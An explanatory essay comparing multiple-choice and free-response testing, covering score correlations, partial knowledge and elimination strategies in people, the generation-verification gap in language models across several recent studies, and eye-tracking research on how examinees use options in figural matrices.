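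Thirteen of the 71 items were at least slightly easier without answer options. Testers call this negative cueing, and the usual explanation is that people who would have written the right answer choose one very tempting distractor instead. Mee and colleagues compared how often people chose the most popular distractor on these items and on the others, and found no significant difference. These items don't fit a model in which a person who can produce an answer always picks it out of a list.

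### Whether the two formats rank people alike

Random assignment made the experiment by Mee and colleagues good for measuring difficulty but poor for comparing people, because each student answered only two items in each format, too few to show who does better with options than without. The researchers could, however, correlate success on each item with the student's score on the rest of the exam, which was entirely multiple choice. The average correlation was 0.18 for items with options and 0.19 for items without, so short answers measured whatever the exam measured just as well as multiple-choice answers did. From this and earlier work, they concluded that the two formats measure "very similar constructs on somewhat different scales".

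Correlating total scores requires the same people to take both formats. The best-known summary of such studies is Michael Rodriguez's 2003 synthesis. Hift reports its average correlation as 0.92 across 21 studies in which the items shared a stem, and 0.85 across 35 in which they didn't. Breuer and colleagues quote a much lower figure, 0.67, from the same synthesis, and also found 0.67 in their own data.

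The figure of 0.67 is an average before any correction for unreliability, and the higher figures presumably come after it. Two short tests can correlate imperfectly just because luck affects both. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by a term that reflects how consistent each test is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

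Reliability runs from 0, for scores that are pure luck, to 1, for scores unaffected by luck. If the multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.8 and the free-response test 0.7, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.67 to 0.90. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the underlying abilities are related, while the uncorrected one is a better guide to how closely two actual scores will agree.

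A corrected correlation of 0.92 falls just short of Cronbach and Meehl's standard for letting one test replace another. Squaring 0.92 gives about 85%, so about 15% of the stable variation between people on either format is not shared with the other. With a correlation of 0.85, the unshared portion is 28%, although much of that may reflect differences in the questions.

How closely the two abilities match also seems to depend on the subject. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-grade students the same questions on mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension in three formats: free response, ordinary multiple choice, and a version in which students cross out the options they think are wrong. They found little sign that format mattered in mathematics and only weak signs that free response measured something different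 in the verbal tests. Hift describes a later study of high-school exams with a clearer pattern, in which the formats correlated at 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in American government and 0.74 in English. This is roughly what one would expect if free response means working out a value in algebra and composing prose in English, because a list of options replaces much more of the work in English.

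Bridgeman (1993), in *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats*, studied mathematics questions from an admissions test for American graduate schools. At the end of a regular test session, examinees answered free-response versions by filling in a grid with numbers. The formats gave different results on individual items, but total scores from the two formats had very similar correlations with other test scores and with undergraduate grades. An admissions office that only wants to predict grades can therefore use either format. The result is weaker evidence that the formats measure the same ability, because two tests can predict grades equally well for different reasons.

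### What a high correlation leaves open

Hift takes high correlations to mean that the formats measure essentially the same thing, and suggests phasing out free response in final medical exams. Hift also makes a practical case, citing a study of university-entrance exams in which a 75-minute multiple-choice test of 16 items was as reliable as a three-hour free-response test. An essay exam may be closer to what the testers care about, but few questions and inconsistent marking can make it rank students less accurately than a multiple-choice test that measures something slightly different. This is a strong argument for using multiple choice to rank students at the end of a medical course.

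These correlations are weaker evidence of whether one particular student can produce answers. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.92 still means that about one pair of students in eight will rank in opposite orders on the two formats, and at 0.85 more than one pair in six will. Most of these pairs will be students of nearly equal ability, and few people seem to have a marked talent for one format. Bleske-Rechek, Zeug and Webb (2007), in *Discrepant performance on multiple-choice and short answer assessments*, looked for such students in three psychology courses and found that only a small fraction consistently did better on one type of question. Someone like Carla is possible but probably rare among students who have taken the same course.

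Format can also shift a whole group's average while the overall correlation stays high. AERA's *How Test Format May Influence Gender Achievement Gaps on State Standardized Tests* (2018), a summary of work by Sean Reardon and colleagues, reports that boys did better relative to girls on state tests with more multiple-choice questions. Bridgeman found no significant effect of format by gender or ethnicity in the graduate admissions test. The two findings needn't conflict, since Reardon and colleagues studied fourth- and eighth-grade tests in English as well as mathematics, and the evidence for a gender effect is generally stronger in language than in mathematics.

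A correlation also gives little evidence of why two scores go together. Children who are good at addition tend to be good at subtraction because the same lessons and diligence produce both skills, yet a child can learn one without the other. Medical students who know more about Guillain-Barré syndrome are probably more likely to think of it and better at judging whether it fits. In the model with Ana and Ben, the chance of thinking of the right answer and the chance of picking it out both rise with study. The correlation supports replacing one format with the other for students taught in much the same way. Among people who learned differently, for instance by drilling on old multiple-choice papers, the two chances might not rise together.

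Correlations between existing scores can't show how an exam's format affects what people study. They describe students who prepared for the exams they expected, and a school that abolished free response would change those expectations. *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, a study of medical exams, starts from the premise that multiple choice encourages students to study for recognition. The evidence that Hift reviews is mixed: some studies found that students prepared more superficially for multiple choice, while others, including an experiment from 1971, found no difference in how they studied. Students' habits, and their beliefs about whether an exam tests facts or understanding, seemed to matter more than the format. Frederiksen's fear that multiple choice drives out the teaching of problem solving is therefore plausible but unproven, and a correlation of 0.92 doesn't refute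 it.

### Partial knowledge

If lucky guesses explain only about one of the 15 points in the experiment by Mee and colleagues, much of the rest probably comes from people who knew something relevant but not enough to write down the answer. They get no credit for that partial knowledge on a free-response test.

In item (b), a student who knows enough to rule out Sydney and Perth has an even chance of choosing Canberra. Without the options, the same student would score zero, as would someone who knows nothing about Australia.

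Over a test of 40 items with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 10 right by guessing, someone who can always rule out two wrong options will get about 20, and someone who knows every answer will get 40. Their expected scores on free response are 0, 0 and 40. Chance will move the first two multiple-choice scores by about three marks either way, so 40 items are usually enough to tell these two people apart. The options therefore give an examiner more information about how much each of them has learned.

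Tomkowicz and Rogers (2005), in *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring*, studied elimination using data from school-leaving exams in Alberta, Canada. They note that ordinary scoring treats examinees as if they either know the answer or guess at random, whereas several researchers have found that people who don't know the answer use what they do know. Teachers and former teachers identified the items that contained an absurd option, meaning one that most examinees know to be wrong. In chemistry, students got 75% of these items right, compared with 65% of the items without such options. In social studies, the figures were 68% and 64%. The items may have differed in other ways, so the absurd options may not account for the whole gap. But items with absurd options separated strong students from weak ones about as well as the others did, which would be surprising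 if elimination were just a trick.

Tomkowicz and Rogers treat elimination as a form of test-wiseness, the skill of using features of a test to raise one's score, and point out that it works best in combination with partial knowledge. A student needs to know some chemistry to tell which options to cross out, but a student who doesn't think of eliminating options will waste that knowledge. Two students with equal knowledge can therefore get different scores, and that difference is construct-irrelevant variance even though every elimination relied on knowledge of chemistry.

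Partial knowledge can also mislead. Melbourne was the seat of Australia's government until 1927, and a student who half remembers this may confidently choose it as the capital, while a classmate who knows nothing has a one-in-four chance of guessing Canberra. The number of correct answers is therefore a rough measure of partial knowledge, which is one reason testers have devised scoring rules that credit it directly.

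How much credit people deserve for ruling out wrong options depends on what the test is supposed to show. If Carla, who can produce 40% of the answers, rules out two of the four options on each remaining item, she will guess half of those right and score 70%. Dan, who can produce 60% and guesses blindly at the rest, also scores 70%. If the test is supposed to show how much they know about the subject, calling them equal is defensible, because Carla knows something about every question and Dan knows nothing about two-fifths of them. But if they will have to work without options to choose from, the equal scores hide the fact that Dan can answer 50% more questions than Carla.

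## Whether language models check answers better than they produce them

Language models, like people, can pick out correct answers that they fail to write themselves. Machine-learning researchers study this as the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a system judges answers and how well it produces them. Developers use the gap to improve a model by having it write several answers and judge them, then keeping the best one or training the model to write more like it. A model that judges answers much better than it writes them will get a multiple-choice score that overstates how well it writes them.

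Judging answers is unusually easy on a multiple-choice item because the correct answer is always listed. Some of how much this guarantee helps can be worked out by logic alone, but the rest requires experiments.

### Three systems that never err

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues compare choosing, verifying and producing answers by imagining a perfect system for each. The perfect chooser receives a question and a list with exactly one correct answer, and always picks it. The perfect verifier receives a question and one candidate answer, and always judges correctly whether it is right. The perfect producer receives only the question and always returns a correct answer. If a system that is perfect at one task can use that skill to do another, the second task is no harder than the first.

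A perfect verifier can choose the correct option by checking each one separately. On item (b), it can check Canberra, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney and pick the city it accepts.

A perfect chooser, which always picks the correct option when the list contains it, can't verify whether a given answer is correct. Suppose someone wants to check whether Melbourne is Australia's capital. If Melbourne is the only option, the chooser returns it, just as it would return Canberra if that were the only option. If Perth is added, the list still doesn't contain the capital, so the chooser's pick doesn't show whether Melbourne is correct.

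The guarantee can even let a chooser produce answers. If someone can write a list that is sure to contain the one right answer, the chooser can pick it out. For item (b), the list could be every Australian city. This works only when there are few enough possibilities to list, so it doesn't work for proofs or essays.

When a question has only one correct answer, a system that can always produce it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. Asked whether Perth is the capital of Australia, it produces "Canberra" and rejects Perth because the names differ. If the answer can take several forms, such as ½ and 0.5, the system also needs a way to tell that they are equivalent. Using the ability to verify answers to produce one can take far more work. Suppose a file opens with a password of eight lower-case letters. The computer verifies any attempt at once, but someone with no other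 information may have to try all 26⁸ strings, about 209 billion, and each extra letter multiplies that number by 26.

Production gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. If A of the S possible strings are correct, a producer that guesses at random and checks each guess with a perfect verifier needs S/A guesses on average. That is 209 billion guesses for the password but only two for the request "write an odd number", since half of all whole numbers are odd.

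When producing an answer gets easier, verifying one doesn't always get easier too, so production can become the easier task. Chandak and colleagues give the example of graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A producer asked for two graphs that differ in more than the arrangement of their points can draw one with three lines and one with four. A verifier may receive two tangled graphs with equal numbers of points and lines, and must then check that no rearrangement turns one into the other.

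Even a model that writes perfect answers can't always choose the right option in such cases. In item (d), its own summary would probably match neither option. So when a question has many correct answers, a low multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a model writes badly.

### Where P and NP come in

Finding the password is the worst case for search, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. Most problems have some structure that a clever method can use, but theorists don't know how much such methods can speed up the search. This is the P versus NP problem, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes as the question of whether every problem whose solution can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly. Here, "quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

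A finished Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check against the rules, but no one knows a quick method of solving grids of every size. *RLVE* (2025) uses this difference to train language models on puzzles that a program can check. The program makes each Sudoku puzzle by blanking out cells in a finished grid, so it never has to solve one.

Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. No one had proved this by the end of November 2026, but that month AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and says theorists have long considered it a warmup for the harder problem.

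*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) states that if P ≠ NP, some problems must be harder to solve than to check. Chandak and colleagues claim more: that if P ≠ NP, producing the answer is computationally harder than verifying it for questions with a unique answer. This is too strong as a general rule, because the product of 7 and 8 is unique and is as easy to find as to check. Nor does the weaker claim establish which exam questions are harder to solve than to check. The theory describes how effort grows with problem size in the worst cases, so it has little bearing on an ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku, which a laptop solves in a moment.

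The theory also covers only problems whose answers can be checked quickly. Item (a) qualifies because anybody can substitute a number into the cubic, but item (b) doesn't, because testing the answer "Canberra" requires already knowing the fact. If models are better at recognising capitals than at naming them, the distinction between P and NP can't explain why.

### Choosing, verifying and producing on two benchmarks

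Chandak and colleagues measured all three skills on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has questions from many academic subjects, with up to ten options each. MATH has competition mathematics problems, and the researchers used only its hardest level. They tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro. They tested the older Qwen2.5 models on MATH, where even a fairly small Qwen3 model gets almost everything right.

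The choosing task gave a model the question with all its options. The verification task gave it the question with one option at a time, and the model marked each option true or false. The production task gave it only the question, and its answer was compared with the key, using a second language model for MMLU-Pro.

Models scored much higher when choosing an answer than when producing or verifying one. Multiple-choice scores suggested that models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) had nearly mastered both benchmarks. But when they had to produce the answers, even the largest models, with 32 billion parameters, got only about 60% right. Verification scores were close to production scores, though the smaller models did worse at verification. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% for verification and 52% for production,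 but it often got a question right by one method and wrong by the other.

These results seem to show that models verify no better than they produce, and that only the guarantee makes multiple choice easy. But the verification scores depend on a strict rule. A model received credit for a question only if it accepted the key and rejected every distractor. If it judges each option correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, its chance of credit on a question with n options is

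P(credit) = aⁿ

If a model judges each option with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it would judge every option correctly 81% of the time with four options and only 60% of the time with ten. Its verification score would therefore be about the same as the largest models' production scores.

With the same judgements, the model will choose the key about 77% of the time if it picks at random among the options it accepts, or among all ten if it accepts none. This score is higher because a model that accepts both the key and one distractor still has an even chance of choosing correctly, but gets no credit under the strict rule. The scoring rules alone would therefore create a 17-point gap between the two skills here, even though the judgements are identical.

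Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a question will probably misjudge several of its options, which concentrates the errors in fewer questions. If a ten-option question counts as correct only when every option is judged correctly, a model with 95% accuracy per option could score as low as 50%, if no question had more than one error, or as high as 95%, if it got all ten options wrong whenever it got any wrong. Part of the measured difficulty of verification therefore comes from the scoring, but determining how much would require the results for individual options.

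The strict rule prevents a model from scoring well by rejecting everything. On a ten-option question, such a model judges nine of the ten candidates correctly without knowing anything. It would score 90% if each judgement counted separately, but it scores zero under the strict rule. A less strict remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model accepts correct candidates and how often it rejects wrong ones. A model that rejects everything then scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

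### Three kinds of gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that researchers have used "generation-verification gap" to mean several different things, and they distinguish three kinds of gap.

A model has a factual gap when it does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". This resembles the difference between recognition and recall in people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap may be larger in language models because verifying an answer requires only a yes or a no, while producing one requires a sequence of words, each chosen from the full vocabulary. Item (b) could show such a gap.

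A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in Sudoku or item (a). Davidson and colleagues attribute it to P versus NP and say that solutions to many problems are provably harder to find than to check. This overstates what anyone has proved about problems in NP. Researchers can measure the gap against right answers, but they can't easily trace it to particular training texts, because a model seems to learn procedures from many scattered examples.

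A model has an aesthetic gap when, like most readers of Shakespeare, it can recognise good work that it can't match. Aesthetic quality has no answer key, so researchers must rely on the preferences of people or of other models. Judging which of two summaries reads better is an example. Item (d) is about faithfulness instead, which a reader can check against the document.

### How models learn and forget invented facts

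Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by teaching models 150 invented facts that no model could have seen before. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences, then trained eight open models, from four families and with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences alone and not on the test questions.

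After each pass through the sentences, the researchers tested whether a model could produce an answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and whether it could verify one. To test verification, they presented right and wrong answers and asked sometimes whether an answer was correct and sometimes whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to agree with everything would not raise a model's score.

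In every model, verification improved before production did, so for a time the model judged proposed answers well but could produce hardly any. The gap usually closed with more training, but in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models, it never did. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts its training text, improved steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

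The researchers next trained the models on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models. So a model may fail to produce a fact because it hasn't yet seen it often enough or because it has partly forgotten it. In either case, it could still answer a multiple-choice item correctly.

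In the last experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence about a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models began producing the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one. But when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was false, which is typical of real updates. A news report that names a new prime minister seldom adds that the previous one no longer holds the office.

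The argument that a system which always produces the right answer can check other answers against its own shows only what such a system could do with its knowledge. A model that checked this way would produce the new cure, notice that the old one differed from it and reject the old one. The models did not do this, even though they reasoned before answering.

The experiment was limited to small models that learned the facts after their main training, and to sentences shorter and clearer than most text on the web. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Davidson and colleagues tested large commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They chose closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which many texts mention; scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer texts mention; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly any mention.

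The models could neither produce nor verify the older and more obscure facts. They could verify somewhat better-covered facts but not produce them, and they did both well for the best-covered facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time.

These figures allow an estimate of the model's score on a two-option test. Suppose two fans disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim separately. If the judgements are independent, it accepts only the right claim in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2%. In the other 27% it accepts both or neither and has to guess at random. It would therefore choose correctly about 84% of the time. A model that knew half the scores and guessed blindly at the rest would get 75%, so the option gain is 9 points. Ordinary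 guessing accounts for the other 25 of the 34 points between 50% and 84%.

Longer reasoning made little difference to how many facts the models could produce. This is expected, since thinking longer doesn't usually bring back a forgotten fact. Smaller versions of the same models had wider gaps between checking answers and producing them. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, refused most questions about the less-covered facts but would still check answers to them.

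How well a model checks answers also depends on which wrong candidates it is given. In a test on weekly music charts, the models were better at rejecting another song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. Test writers look for distractors like the song from an adjacent week.

Earlier work by other researchers found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap has closed because training texts cover those facts so well. Their results make this plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody outside the company can inspect the training data.

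### When the gap seems to run the other way

In 2023, researchers were more struck by the opposite pattern, in which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that people need to produce it. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 language datasets in two forms. The model either wrote a response, which crowd workers judged, or picked the correct response from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse than people at choosing.

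The hypothesis compares models with people. It predicts that if a model and a person write equally well, the person will choose better. A model can fit this prediction and still choose better than it writes. For example, a model and a person might both succeed at 70% of writing tasks, while the person chooses correctly 95% of the time and the model 80%. The model would fit the hypothesis but still show the usual gap, with choosing more accurate than writing. West and colleagues found something similar with images, where the models they tested chose less accurately than people but more accurately than they produced.

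The most striking result came from news summaries, where GPT-4 picked the correct one every time if the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time if they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 wrote good summaries but often failed to recognise one, which can happen when a task has many correct answers. A model writing a summary needs only one acceptable version and can keep to safe statements, but to choose one it has to find the errors in someone else's sentences. A score for choosing therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the wrong options were to spot.

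Unlike GPT-4, later models write out long reasoning before they answer, and newer evidence points in a different direction. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians then marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, counting a step as correct only if it was true and properly justified. Each model also marked its own solutions. On almost every problem, the share of steps it judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly.

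Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but a model needs little skill at checking to do better at verifying. Suppose 60% of the steps a model writes are correct. If it approves every step, it judges 60% of them correctly without checking anything, which equals the share it wrote correctly. To do better than that, it only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

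Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as checkers. Many approved nearly everything, and the weaker ones failed because they hardly ever found a mistake. In balanced accuracy on single steps, GPT-5 scored 87%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%, and Llama 3.3 scored 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, which led the researchers to suggest that checking may require some solving ability. For proofs, at least, checking is not fully independent of the ability to solve problems.

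Models also have particular trouble finding their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it approved wrong solutions that it or a closely related model had written.

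Lu and colleagues measured the gap by its practical value. A model answers a question repeatedly until a checker accepts an answer, and the gain is

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, 22 points more than among all answers.

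Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. A model that has checked its answer while working it out has little left to find on a second look. This supports the idea that producing an answer often includes checking it, so a small gain from further checking can be a sign that a model already verifies a great deal.

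### Judging prose

The aesthetic gap is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what good writing is. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, partly avoids this difficulty by using real books, letters and newspapers from 1831 to 1930 as the standard. A model might have to answer a question about education in India as a particular Indian historian would have in 1922. The best models scored above 90% on factual questions and on filling gaps in passages, but no higher than 72% on tasks like this one.

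Underwood and colleagues then collected answers that had received less than half marks. They asked the model that had written each answer to choose between it and the authentic passage. The reasoning models chose the authentic passage in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On a two-option test, they would therefore have received credit for roughly three-quarters of the questions for which they had failed to write a good answer.

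This is why the benchmark doesn't use multiple choice. Underwood and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with West and colleagues' findings: imitating the past may be unusually hard to do and easy to criticise, or reasoning may have changed how well models judge answers relative to how well they produce them. Their own results can't show which explanation is right. The distractors also differed, since West and colleagues used wrong summaries designed to be tempting, while those in *Chronologic* were answers already known to be poor. Even the best models write in a recognisably artificial style, so a model might pick the authentic passage for its prose without noticing that its own answer expressed the wrong opinions.

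Motwani and colleagues looked for a gap between how well models judge short stories and how well they write them. They had a model write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and select the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the selected stories to single attempts. This advantage appeared with only two stories to choose from and grew with the number of stories. It was also larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had already measured the gap this way, comparing a model's average answer with the one it ranked best out of several.

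A language model's preferences are a doubtful standard for fiction, but Motwani and colleagues also had evidence from human readers. They used the smaller model's own judgements to train it to write better, and readers then preferred its stories to the untrained version's 70.5% of the time. Its judgements must therefore have reflected something that people value. But the model selected only from stories it had written, so the experiment shows that a model can recognise its better drafts, not that it can recognise stories better than it could write.

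### What each gap does to a multiple-choice score

If a model checks facts better than it produces them, its multiple-choice score is most inflated where the facts are obscure. The name of Australia's capital appears so often in training data that a current model that picks Canberra in item (b) can almost certainly also name it without options. A model that picks the right answer on the 2013 basketball scores would often be unable to produce it. A tester can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but can consider how much people have written about the facts on the test and try a sample of the more obscure questions without options. When a fact has changed, a model may produce the current answer without options but pick an outdated one from the distractors, in which case the multiple-choice score understates what it can produce.

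The computational gap between producing and checking an answer depends on how much searching the options save. In item (a), they reduce the candidates from sixteen to four, but a reasoning model would easily work through all sixteen. At the other extreme, an item might ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number and list four pairs. Ordinary computers can't factor such a number, but they can multiply the pairs, so the item tests only multiplication. Moderately difficult math problems lie between these extremes, and the results on MATH show that the options can still make a large difference there. Problems that require a proof raise another difficulty, because a model that picks the right final answer may have reached it by steps that a mathematician would reject.

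A gap between how well a model judges writing and how well it writes can distort the score in either direction. With poor distractors, a model gets credit for recognising writing that it can't match, as in *Chronologic*. With subtle distractors, a model that writes good summaries can fail to pick out a good one, as GPT-4 did. Evidence that a model writes well has to include something it wrote, however hard the distractors are.

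## Finding out how examinees use the options

An examinee who marks 2 in item (a) may have factorised the cubic or substituted the options, and the score is the same either way. To find out which, researchers collect evidence about the response process. They ask people to talk or write about their thinking, or they track eye movements or log clicks. With language models, they read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

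### What each method can catch

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever goes through their minds as they work. A student might say that 4 can't be the root because it doesn't divide 30, a step that the answer sheet wouldn't show. But people can't report what happens too fast to put into words, such as recognising a familiar disease at a glance. Von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, also warn that asking people about their thinking sometimes changes how they solve problems. Some researchers avoid this by asking only after people have finished, but the reports then rely on memory. Researchers can easily collect written explanations from a whole class during an exam, but a student who guessed can write a justification for the guess.

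An eye tracker records where people look many times a second, without their having to report anything. On a multiple-choice item, the useful measures are how soon a person first looks at the options and how often their gaze moves between the options and the question. Researchers still have to infer why the person looks there. A student whose eyes move from an equation to the option 2 and back may be substituting 2, or may have already found the root and be checking it.

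All these methods are better at refuting a claim about scores than at proving one. Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, take this point from the test theorists Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy. They illustrate it with an item much like (a), which students can answer by solving an equation or by trying the five options in turn. If the successful students mostly try the options, their scores are poor evidence of skill in algebra. If they don't, the tester has ruled out one objection, but the students might still have memorised the answer or copied it.

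Substitution supports some claims about item (a) and undermines others, so before the recording starts, the tester also needs an account of how people work in the target situation to compare with what examinees do.

### Two ways to complete a matrix

Psychologists have studied how examinees use options most closely in figural matrices, a common item type in intelligence tests. The examinee sees a grid of figures, usually three by three, with the bottom right cell empty, and has to find the figure that completes the pattern. These items are meant to measure fluid reasoning, the ability to work out rules in unfamiliar material.

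In an invented example, the top row of a grid contains one circle, two circles and three circles. The middle row has one, two and three squares, and the bottom row has one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The shapes are white in the first column, grey in the second and black in the third. The options are three black triangles, two black triangles, three white triangles and three black squares.

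An examinee can solve it by constructive matching. The examinee looks along the rows and finds that the number rises by one while the shape stays the same, then looks down the columns and finds that the colour stays the same. Together, these rules give three black triangles. The examinee looks for that figure among the options only after working this out.

The other way is response elimination. The examinee soon turns to the options, picks one and checks it against the grid. Two black triangles can't be right because both figures above the gap contain three shapes, and three white triangles can't be right because the column is black. The examinee goes back and forth between the options and the grid until one option remains, and never has to imagine the missing figure.

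An examinee can also find the key without looking at the grid. Of the four options, three contain three shapes, three are black and three are triangles. Only one option has all three of these common features, and it is the key. The shortcut works because test writers often make distractors by altering one feature of the correct figure. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, call it "counting". They cite earlier work in which counting was enough to identify the key in about half the items of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, one of the best-known tests of this kind, and in 75% of the items in another test.

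Counting distorts the score because examinees can do it without knowing the rules that the test is about. Elimination is harder to judge. Rejecting the white triangles requires finding the colour rule, which is part of the skill the test is meant to measure, but the examinee can find the rules one at a time and can see from the options what might vary.

### What eye movements reveal

Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, tracked the eyes of 38 six-year-olds, 43 nine-year-olds and 51 adults as they solved 24 matrices each. In an earlier study, the five- and six-year-olds who did best moved their gaze between the grid and the options more often, which suggested that elimination might suit young children. But people who spend longer on a problem have more time to look back and forth, so Niebaum and Munakata divided the number of these movements by the time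 spent looking at the problem.

| | 6-year-olds | 9-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds before first look at the options | 2.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Average moves between grid and options, per second | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between score and time before first look | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The adults had harder problems than the children, so their averages aren't directly comparable. But within each group, people who waited longer before looking at the options scored higher. Those who moved between the grid and the options at a higher rate scored lower, with correlations of −0.67 among the six-year-olds and −0.56 among the adults. This correlation was weaker among the nine-year-olds and narrowly missed statistical significance. After correcting for time, Niebaum and Munakata found no sign that elimination was a good strategy for young children.

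Eleven of the six-year-olds scored below chance and might have misunderstood the task. Their errors suggest that their method was to pick a figure that already appeared in the grid. Leaving these children out lowered the correlation between waiting and scoring from 0.76 to 0.66, so most of the relationship did not depend on them.

People also changed their approach from one problem to the next. On harder problems, the nine-year-olds and adults waited longer before looking at the options, but then moved between the grid and the options more times in total. This suggests that they mixed strategies, as some adults in other studies have described doing. Sorting people into constructors and eliminators would miss this. In the invented example, someone might work out that the missing figure contains three shapes, cross out the option with two, and go back to the grid for the next rule.

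Von Gugelberg and Troche found the same link with ability in a larger group, but also found that measures of eye movement can conflict. They gave 217 people 30 minutes to complete the 36 items of the Raven's test, which get progressively harder. Their main analysis covered the 164 people who finished and had usable recordings. The estimated correlation between reasoning ability and the rate of movement between grid and options was −0.67. This rate fell slightly as the test went on, which is a sign of more constructive matching. But people also spent a smaller share of their time on each item before first looking at the options, which is a sign of less constructive matching.

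An examinee who glances at the options early and then studies the grid for a long time would produce both patterns. The glance might be the start of elimination, or only a way to learn which kinds of feature matter. The recording would look the same either way, so a single measure of gaze is a poor basis for concluding that someone used the options improperly.

### Does elimination spoil the score?

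People who eliminate options tend to score lower. Elimination might be a worse method that loses them marks, or they might turn to it when they can't work out the answer, in which case their low scores come from the difficulty they were already having.

These explanations have different consequences for the test. If everyone tries to construct the answer first and eliminates options only after failing, weaker solvers will pick up some marks by elimination, which narrows the gap between them and stronger solvers but mostly leaves their ranking unchanged. If some people go straight to the options because it takes less effort, while others with the same ability do not, their scores will differ for a reason unrelated to reasoning ability (construct-irrelevant variance).

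In 2013 the psychologists Martin Arendasy and Markus Sommer found evidence that people fall back on elimination when a problem exceeds their capacity. This fits findings that people with a larger working memory, the short-term store in which we keep and manipulate information, are more likely to use constructive matching. Someone who has worked out one rule must remember it while looking for the next, whereas they can look back at the options on the page.

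However, Pallentin and colleagues cite a study in which people with less working memory who constructed their answers could outscore people with more working memory who eliminated options. Some of the difference in scores therefore seems to come from the choice of method. Some might also come from motivation, since constructing an answer takes effort and a person who is trying hard may do better for other reasons.

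Watching people choose their own strategy can't separate these causes, but changing the format to make elimination difficult helps. If elimination does no harm, the changed test should measure the same thing about as well as before. If it does harm, scores on the changed test should agree better with other measures of reasoning (higher convergent validity).

In a second study with 1,890 people, Arendasy and Sommer systematically altered the response options to make elimination less useful, and the test's construct validity improved. One way to do this is to add an option for when none of the figures is correct, as *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* did. An examinee who has rejected all but one figure must then still check the last one.

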